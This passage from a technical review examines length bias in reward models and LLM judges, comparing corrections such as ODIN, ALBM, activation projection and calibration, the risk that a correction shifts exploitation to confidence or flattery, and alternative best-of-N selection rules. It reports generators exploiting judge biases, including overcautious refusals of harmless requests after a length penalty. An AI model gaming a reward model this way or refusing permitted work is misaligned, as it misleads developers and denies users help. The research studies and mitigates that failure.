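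| Reward model | Accuracy | Pooled correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | +0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN lost more than four points of accuracy here, but almost none in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Removing length lowers accuracy more when the human labels depend more on length. The drop is a real loss only if the labelers were right to prefer the longer answers.

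The division into two kinds of pairs is based on the answers' lengths, not the content of the questions, so it doesn't show that ALBM identifies which questions call for detail. A separate test on questions from four online forums provides better evidence, because ALBM relied more on length in the forums where human ratings were more closely related to length.

In Bu and colleagues' tests, a generator trained against ALBM won 37% of comparisons with one trained against the uncorrected model and lost 28%. A generator trained against ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. They did not test best-of-N selection.

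### Removing a length direction from the activations

Editing a trained reward model's activations avoids retraining it. A reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h, and its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum, w·h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in h that separates long answers from short ones and remove it:

1. Collect long and short answers to the same questions and record h at the last token of each.
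2. Subtract the average h of the short answers from that of the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
3. Before computing any score, replace h with h − (p·h)p.

The corrected score is w·h − (w·p)(p·h). Suppose w·p is 0.3, and p·h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The correction takes 1.2 points off the long answer and 0.3 off the short one. If a judge penalizes length, w·p is negative and the correction adds points instead, whereas a fixed length penalty would increase that judge's bias against long answers.

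For best-of-64 selection on open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues found p without quality labels, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. On separate prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation across five reward models from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy after selection on GSM8K questions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, even with a direction fitted to GSM8K candidates.

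The effect was larger in the controlled test with concise and wordy solutions. The table shows accuracy with wordy correct solutions minus accuracy with concise ones, in percentage points, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
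| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The four newer models kept their accuracy on concise solutions. DeBERTa, which had relied almost entirely on length, now chose the correct solution slightly less than half the time, whether that solution was wordy or concise.

A single direction doesn't always contain all the information about length. In a related test, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long answers from short ones, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The second classifier did no better than chance for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it still ranked a random long answer above a random short one 77% of the time.

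The same procedure nearly eliminated the penalty for hedged answers, which had averaged 23 percentage points, but it worked poorly for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 37% to 16%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, acceptance of the correction also fell, from 57% to 17%.

### Editing the last layer or single neurons

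When the score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, removing p from h gives the same score as replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)p. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits the weights directly. It uses rewritten answers to find a direction for each of several features, including length and confident tone, and sets how much of each direction to remove by limiting the loss of accuracy. For a new set of answers, the program selects which features to correct using only the answers and their scores.

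In a best-of-N test with a Mistral-based reward model, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers selected after editing as less wordy, less sycophantic and similar in quality. Across five reward models, correcting several features at once raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. A gain on Hard pairs alone doesn't rule out overcorrection, though, because calibration also improved FsfairX on Hard pairs while making it much worse on Easy pairs.

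Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons throughout the model. Using 500 validation examples, they measure how each neuron's activation correlates with five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They take the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, most of which are in the early layers, and fix each at its median value. Those neurons then have the same activations for answers of different lengths, so they can't contribute to the difference in scores.

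Shinoda and colleagues edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. They emphasize that their method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, but accuracy on Hard pairs changed little, rising from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and falling from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX.

### Changing the instructions of an LLM judge

Users of a commercial LLM judge usually can't retrain it or edit its activations, but they can change its prompt. Soumik compared several prompts against a plain request for a verdict. One asked the judge to reason step by step. A combined version added a five-criterion rubric and ran the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

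The length scores come from the same 50 pairs as before, and positive values mean a preference for longer answers. Agreement is measured against human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Length score, plain | Length score, reasoning | Length score, combined | Agreement, plain | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
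| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

The combined prompt made four of the five judges more favorable to longer answers, but it also raised agreement with people by 4.5 to 11.5 points for three of them. The rubric may be part of the reason, since two of its criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning. Each length score is based on only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes could be chance, but GPT-4o's score rose by 0.32, a net shift of 16 pairs.

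Reasoning did reduce the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer is superficially appealing. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on the same benchmark from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes the harm from swapping to ties that replace correct verdicts.

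None of these prompts tests a plain instruction to ignore length, like the one in the original MT-Bench prompt. But the results show that a more careful prompt can improve a judge's overall agreement with people without reducing its preference for longer responses.

### All prompts together or one prompt at a time

The earlier example with questions about the Titanic, boiled eggs and cars shows why a pooled correction can fail. Its judge had a pooled correlation of 0.85 between length and score but no correlation within any prompt, so there was no linear length preference to remove from selection. There are at least two ways to bring the pooled correlation to zero:

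- Add about 3.6 points to every Titanic answer, which changes no choice.
- Fit a straight line to all nine answers and subtract it. The line rises by 0.0097 points per word, so a 360-word answer about cars must now lead a 260-word one by 0.97 points to win. The average within-prompt correlation goes from 0 to −0.31.

The second correction creates a bias against length in a judge that had none. Calibration can do this because it fits one curve to answers from many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues report that calibration cut the average pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 but strengthened the within-prompt correlation in most newer reward models.

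ODIN and FiMi-RM also measure correlation over batches that mix prompts. The ranking loss doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, so a model could satisfy the correlation term with such shifts alone, as in the first case. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, both methods changed the length of the selected answers, so they must have done more than shift the scores this way. ALBM's correlation term has the same weakness, but its prompt-dependent weight lets the role of length differ between prompts.

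The projection of Fein and colleagues suits selection best, because its direction comes from long and short answers to the same questions, which cancels most differences between prompts. Correlations pooled across prompts can make the projection look like a failure when it has worked. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalizes wordiness, it shrank the penalty but raised the pooled correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44.

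Shinoda and colleagues directly compare three other corrections within prompts. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 generators produced five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and reward models scored them. The table shows how often the highest-scored answer was longer than the lowest-scored one.

| Correction | FsfairX | GRM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 41.1% | 25.7% |
| Local regression | 41.7% | 52.7% |
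| Neurons fixed at their medians | 63.4% | 51.7% |

If longer answers were no better on average, an unbiased judge would pick the longer one about 50% of the time. The fixed penalty overcorrected with both reward models, and much more with GRM, which had little preference for length to begin with. Local regression overcorrected with FsfairX but not with GRM. Fixing neurons left FsfairX's preference for longer answers intact.

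Calibration could avoid the pooling problem by subtracting each prompt's average length and score from those of its candidates before fitting score against length. In the three-question example, the slope of that fit is zero, so the correction would leave every score unchanged.

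## Whether removing the length bias moves it elsewhere

A correction can bring the correlation between score and length to zero without improving the selected answers. Length may have carried information about quality, which the correction removes. The judge's scores may also depend on other features, such as confident wording, that decide more of the selections once length no longer does. A developer has to compare the answers selected before and after the correction to tell these outcomes apart.

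### Two measurements and the outcomes they separate

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by how they change the output's average true quality and the surface features that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Untargeted features stay the same | Some untargeted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
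| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Substitution occurs when a length correction leads the judge to favor another feature unrelated to true quality. A shift toward answers with more accurate citations doesn't count, because citation accuracy is related to quality. A change within the margin of error counts as no change.

The earlier linear model can produce most of these outcomes. Let

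score = quality + 0.5 × length + b × confidence + noise,

where each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and let the correction remove exactly the length term. The table shows the selected answer's quality and confidence at N = 64, in standard deviations above the average candidate, before and after the correction.

| b | Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Quality | Confidence | Outcome |
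|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 to 1.66 | 0 to 0 | Success |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.77 to 1.66 | 0 to 0 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.56 to 1.56 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Neutral substitution |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.65 to 1.56 | 0.37 to 0.78 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.48 to 1.56 | 0.74 to 0.78 | Improvement with a side effect |

In the two substitution rows, longer answers hedge more, so the length bonus offset the preference for confidence. Removing the bonus doubles the confidence of the selected answers.

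Confidence rises slightly even in the last row, where length is unrelated to everything else. Best-of-64 selection always returns the top-scoring candidate, so removing length from the score gives everything left in it, including the other biases, more influence on the choice. A small side effect is therefore normal and does not mean the correction has failed.

### Two corrections tested with best-of-64 selection

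Lamparth and colleagues applied two corrections to the five reward models discussed earlier: Huang and colleagues' local-regression calibration, and Fein and colleagues' projection, which removes a length direction from the model's activations. They fitted each correction on separate prompts, used each corrected model to select from 64 candidates, and compared the selections with those of the uncorrected model. A length-controlled win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference.

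| Reward model (AlpacaEval) | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
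| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models switched from favoring longer candidates to favoring shorter ones. Under the linear model, the calibrated Skywork-Qwen-0.6B would select answers about 0.53 standard deviations shorter than average, compared with 0.21 longer before calibration.

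Projection moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its slight preference for shorter answers almost disappeared, and its selections got worse.

| Reward model (GSM8K) | Within-prompt correlation, calibration | Projection | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
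| DeBERTa | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

On GSM8K, calibration pushed the newer models the other way, toward longer solutions. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096 across all models, and from 0.02 to 0.12 among the four newer ones. The overall rise was smaller because calibration nearly eliminated DeBERTa's large correlation.

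The opposite directions probably come from differences between prompts. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers may tend to get high scores, so the fitted curve rises with length and subtracting it penalizes longer answers to the same prompt. In mathematics, hard questions tend to get long solutions and low scores, so the curve falls with length and subtracting it rewards longer solutions.

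Most of the effects on quality are small. Calibration lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and projection raised it by 3.6 points for DeBERTa, but no other correction changed it by more than 0.6 points. Nine of the ten win rates are statistically significantly different from 50%, but only two by more than two points. Length control also doesn't completely remove the influence of length on the win rate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

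The comparison favors the projection method over the calibration. Fein and Lamparth developed both the projection method and this test. The within-prompt measure favors the projection because it is the only one of the two methods that compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues also used the calibration at its default strength, without tuning. A straight-line estimate from the AlpacaEval correlations suggests that about two thirds of that strength would have brought the correlation to zero for Skywork-Llama-8B, and about 30% would have been enough for the two Skywork-Qwen models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, any amount of calibration makes the correlation worse. Tuning would therefore have helped, but only with a different setting for each judge.

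The test is evidence that corrections can fail in selection. But Lamparth and colleagues also did not measure confidence, formatting or any other untargeted feature of the selected answers, so the test can't distinguish overcorrection from the bias moving to another feature.

### A length penalty during training

The direct evidence for substitution comes from training, which can change a generator far more than selection can. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps. The generator wrote four answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

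In the table below, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers briefly in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
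| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

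Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This explanation is plausible, since Skywork-Llama-8B penalizes hedged answers, but they did not test whether that preference drove the change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, but 0.15 of that came from a fall in accuracy, so overcorrection could explain much of the result. The confidence figures also come from prompts that asked for a probability, not from the wording of the answers that the reward model scored.

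The experiment used one generator, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied between seeds. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. Another untargeted feature, how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, showed no clear trend.

The feature exploited in place of length may vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team's experiment with the same kind of penalty, three other generators and a different reward model. In that experiment, the remaining exploitation consisted of overcautious refusals, though the team did not compare them with an unpenalized model's refusals.

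Best-of-N selection can't reproduce the whole effect, because it doesn't change the generator. It could cause a comparable harm by choosing a confident wrong candidate over a hedged correct one. How often this happens depends on which features correlate with length among the candidates.

A length correction that pushes a judge toward short answers might also make it select more flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. But when the researchers measured flattery by the models' separate one-word verdicts instead, they found no reliable relation with length.

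### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can certify a correction. This covers benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fixed test set records how the correction changes the scores of particular answers. It may also include their true quality and all their surface features.
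2. The effect on the output depends on how length is related to quality and to other features in the answers that the generator writes.
3. Generators can differ in this respect while the judge, the correction and the test set stay the same.
4. Therefore, the same test result is compatible with success, overcorrection and substitution.

The proof is an example in which the judge's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Length, confidence and quality are independent in the test answers. The generators differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality.

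The proof covers training with a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from its original behavior. The correction then changes quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality and β is the strength of the penalty. The same formula gives the change in confidence if ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. The table uses β = 1 and also shows the changes that the same correction would cause in best-of-64 selection, in standard deviations. Generators A to D follow the proof, and E is an addition.

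| Generator | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Training: quality, confidence | Best-of-64: quality, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5, 0 | +0.83, 0 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.98, −0.37 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2, −0.5 | +0.32, −0.02 |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5, 0 | −0.10, +0.49 |
| E | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2, +0.5 | −0.16, +0.90 |

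In training, the correction succeeds for generator A, improves quality with a side effect for B, causes harmful substitution for C and overcorrects for D. C gets its label even though its answers become less confident, because the definition counts a change in confidence in either direction. Generator E is closer to the usual meaning of "substitution", since its quality falls as its confidence rises.

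### Whether the theorem applies to best-of-N selection

The theorem is about training, but its conclusion also applies to best-of-64 selection. There, the same correction raises quality with A and lowers it with E, and no result on the fixed test set could distinguish the two cases.

However, individual results do not carry over between training and selection. With generator C, the correction lowers quality in training but raises it in selection. Selection always takes the top-ranked response, so removing the effect of length gives quality more influence. In training with a fixed KL penalty, the correction only removes one source of pressure, along with the quality improvement that came with it. A correction that fails in training may therefore still work in best-of-N selection.

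The theorem is also much less of an obstacle for a developer who tests the judge on the generator's own answers, because the proof requires test answers that differ from those. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the generator, so one pool of its candidates contains both the old judge's winner and the new judge's. The developer can score the pool with both versions of the judge and compare the winners. If the judge is instead used to train the generator, the new answers may be ones that the original generator almost never wrote, so testing on a pool of old answers is less reliable.

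A companion theorem shows that the two measurements, taken on the output before and after the correction, are enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of features.

When quality falls and no other feature changes, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction was removing a real signal. In the earlier linear model with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, every fraction lowers quality, so the developer should use the judge uncorrected.

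### Whether the list of features ever ends

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They accept that even a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel." An automated search can add features to the panel, but it can't prove that none are missing.

How much this matters depends on the measure of quality. If an answer key or careful raters capture everything users care about, harmful substitution lowers measured quality even when nobody tracked the feature responsible. The list then helps explain the loss but isn't needed to detect it. If the measure is partial, like MMLU in the training experiment, the list may provide the only warning.

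Best-of-N selection also limits where a new bias can appear, because a feature can affect the choice only if it varies among the generator's candidates. A length correction matters only on prompts where it changes the winner, so a developer can compare the old and new winners on those prompts without deciding in advance which differences to look for.

### What 30 correction papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to certify a successful correction. Five had evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting, although for the calibration and projection methods that evidence came only from the best-of-64 test. Twelve reported better quality in selected or trained outputs but did not track a sufficient list of untargeted features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's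 effect on output quality. No paper measured confidence in the output.

Some of the surveyed results do point to losses or side effects:

- Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that preferred answers were no longer longer on average. On web questions, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.
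- *Patterning in Practice* gave less weight to training pairs that taught a preference for elaborate answers. Some of those pairs had favored a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. On one set of safety questions where the better answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell by 44 points.
- A method called CROME, which trains reward models on answers with deliberately altered features, improved results in best-of-N selection. Refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the uncorrected judge at every N tested.

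The CROME result is the closest to a direct measurement of substitution in selection, and the effect is small.

### The case for the correction methods

Tests of correction methods have measured output quality, which arguably matters most. Huang and colleagues trained generators with four combinations of language model and reward model, and calibration raised the length-controlled win rate in all four, by 6.8 to 9.6 points. They also tested the generators on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training with uncorrected scores had lowered the average, and calibration recovered 0.9 to 3.0 points of the loss. The average could hide a decline on one benchmark, but these results are hard to reconcile with a serious general loss of quality. In selection, Zhao and colleagues found that their method improved both raw and length-controlled win rates at N = 8.

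The best-of-64 test exposed a problem with pooling prompts, but it used only one value of the constant that Huang and colleagues provide for weakening the correction.

One could also reply that the standard for certification is too strict. Almost any correction changes some other feature a little, as the linear model shows, and no one can list every feature, so failing to meet the standard is weak evidence of harm. The uncorrected judge hasn't met it either, and a developer who rejects a correction still relies on a judge with known biases. The developer is choosing between two imperfect judges, and the choice depends mainly on which one selects better answers from the developer's own generator. In the best-of-64 test, projection was the better choice for DeBERTa, while AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on AlpacaEval with no correction.

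## Changing the selection rule instead of the judge

A developer who trusts neither the original judge nor the corrected one can keep the judge but rely on it less. Plain best-of-N selection always returns the top-scoring candidate, and the judge's errors do the most harm at the top of the ranking. Alternatives are to draw fewer candidates, sometimes select one without the top score, or combine the score with other information.

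### Tuning the number of candidates

The simplest change is to lower N. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best N from a sample of answers that have both a judge score and a trusted measure of quality:

1. Replace each judge score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Record the true quality Q(u) at each rank.
3. Solve ∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + N log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0 for N, and round to a whole number.

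The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes with N, so the solution is the N at which extra candidates stop helping. Suppose Q(u) = u − u^100. Quality then rises with rank up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. HedgeTune returns N = 10, where expected quality is 0.82. With either 1 candidate or 100, it is 0.49.

HedgeTune needs quality labels only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But if that evaluator shares the verifier's bias toward long answers, HedgeTune will choose an N that suits that bias. It also sets one N for all prompts, although the best N can differ greatly between them.

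In one test, Khalaf and colleagues altered the scores of 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt so that the judge was perfect except at the top, where a higher score meant lower quality. With errors in only the top 5% of answers, a tuned rule that didn't always pick the top-scoring answer improved expected quality by about 10% over plain best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward. This design suits the method because it confines the errors to extreme scores. In a more realistic test, they trained small judges on another reward model's preferences and tuned selection on 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in quality when there was one. When a judge gave worse answers higher scores throughout its range, the best setting was to pick at random.

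### Stopping early without quality labels

Yano and colleagues choose a stopping point for each prompt from the judge's scores alone. As candidates arrive, their program fits two normal curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. It then estimates N*, the number of candidates at which the highest-scoring incorrect answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one. Sampling stops at N* candidates, but only if the curve with the lower mean is also the wider one. The program always draws at least 32 candidates, because the theory is inaccurate for small pools.

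The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 candidates. "Hacked problems" are those where judge hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Hacked problems, no stopping | Hacked problems, early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
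| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

On the hacked problems, early stopping recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost after N = 32. Across all problems it made almost no difference, and with a budget of 512 it slightly lowered accuracy for all four models. Its main benefit is that it reduces computation.

The rule fails when incorrect answers have the higher average score and the narrower spread. Accuracy falls at first and recovers later, but the program treats the incorrect answers as the correct ones and may stop before the recovery. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduced that to 0.4%, and the rule could still act on most of the cases prone to hacking.

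Early stopping can help against length bias if incorrect answers vary more in length than correct ones. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, both groups have random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.5 points per standard deviation of length. If incorrect answers vary twice as much in length, their scores spread more widely and the crossover is at about 300 candidates. If both groups vary equally in length, there is no crossover, so there is no reason to stop early.

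The method works only for questions with right and wrong answers. For advice or summaries, scores needn't fall into two groups.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N selection draws one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities that increase with the score:

probability of selecting yᵢ = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/β).

With β near zero, this is plain best-of-N selection, and with a very large β, it is a random pick.

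Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a more cautious rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It gives each candidate the weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Candidates below the cutoff are never selected, and above it the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The program draws N candidates to calculate λ, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first that it accepts.

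The straight line limits how much more likely any answer can become. In plain selection that limit is N, so drawing more candidates also increases exposure to the judge's rare large errors. Under the pessimistic rule, β sets the limit, so the developer can raise N without raising the limit. Huang and colleagues prove that expected quality then stays above a fixed floor however large N becomes, though it can still decline toward that floor.

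Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a simpler rule with a similar effect. The rule ranks the N candidates, keeps the top 1/M of them, and returns one of these at random. For any N, no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was before selection.

The table applies these rules to the four answers about the wine stain. The percentages are the chances of selecting each answer.

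| Rule | A (quality 6) | B (quality 9) | C (quality 4) | D (quality 7) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Soft, β = 0.5 | 4% | 21% | 6% | 69% | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.45 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% | 7.7 |
| Random pick from the top half | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 8.0 |

All three alternatives do better here because the judge's only serious mistake is its top choice. If the judge had ranked B first, each would have done worse than plain selection.

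### Adapting to the top scores

The right degree of caution may differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a formula that moves between exponential and straight-line weights:

w(y) = (1 + (α − 1)·r(x, y)/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

The scores lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a constant that plays the same role as β in soft selection. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes soft selection, and at α = 2 the weight is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scored 0.95 is 33 times as likely to win as one scored 0.60 when α is near 1, about 2.1 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.5 times as likely at α = 2. Most of the change happens between α = 1 and α = 1.5.

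To set α for a prompt, the program looks at how closely the best scores crowd toward the maximum. It takes the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and calculates

κ = average of log((1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)) over the top K,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), with κ₀ equal to the median κ over all prompts. If the top scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 and the next is 0.60, κ is 1.39. For a prompt with the median κ, α is 1.5.

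Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many candidates score near the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, which were rare and enormous. In Hsu and colleagues' theory, selection should be cautious when high scores are common and bold when they are rare.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, plain and soft selection typically improved and then got worse. The pessimistic rule leveled off early, and the adaptive rule reached a higher peak without the later decline. However, Hsu and colleagues write the pessimistic rule with weights proportional to the score, omitting the cutoff λ that Huang and colleagues use. If they ran it in that form, it was much less selective than the original, which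 may explain why it stopped improving so soon.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. More fundamentally, the shape of the top scores doesn't indicate whether the answers with those scores are good. Yano and colleagues point out that plain selection can keep improving even with a heavy tail if correct answers dominate the tail.

### Whether plain best-of-N is suboptimal

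Huang and colleagues argue that plain best-of-N selection is suboptimal even with the best possible N. They judge a selection rule by the expected true quality of the answers it selects. They measure the judge's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. They compare each rule with a hypothetical better model whose good answers the generator also produces, though less often.

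Under these assumptions, the smallest shortfall any rule can guarantee is proportional to ε, and the pessimistic rule achieves this with the right β. Plain selection can guarantee only a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the shortfalls are 0.01 for the pessimistic rule and 0.046 for plain selection. Plain selection does worse because a larger N finds rarer good answers but also makes it more likely to select an answer the judge overrates. Soft selection can also fall short of the best guarantee at every β.

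Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion when they measure performance by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the generator, with ties counted as half. They measure the judge's error by how often it misjudges pairs of ordinary answers. By win rate, plain selection with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic rule can do worse than their top-share rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

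They defend the win rate by arguing that people usually supply comparisons, not numerical values. Their measure of error also suits best-of-N selection better in one respect, because doubling every score leaves the selected answer unchanged but can greatly change ε.

Win rate and average quality differ most as criteria when rare answers are extremely bad. Suppose ordinary answers are about equally good, and a selector returns one that is half a point better 99% of the time and one that is 100 points worse 1% of the time. Its win rate is 99%, but it lowers average quality by about half a point. For medical advice or commands that can delete files, average quality is the better criterion. Win rate makes more sense when no answer is disastrous and quality has no natural scale.

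The theorems in the two papers, both co-written by Adam Block, are compatible. When answers are either right or wrong, the two criteria agree and tuned plain selection is optimal. Both papers also find that plain selection can be hacked when N is too large.

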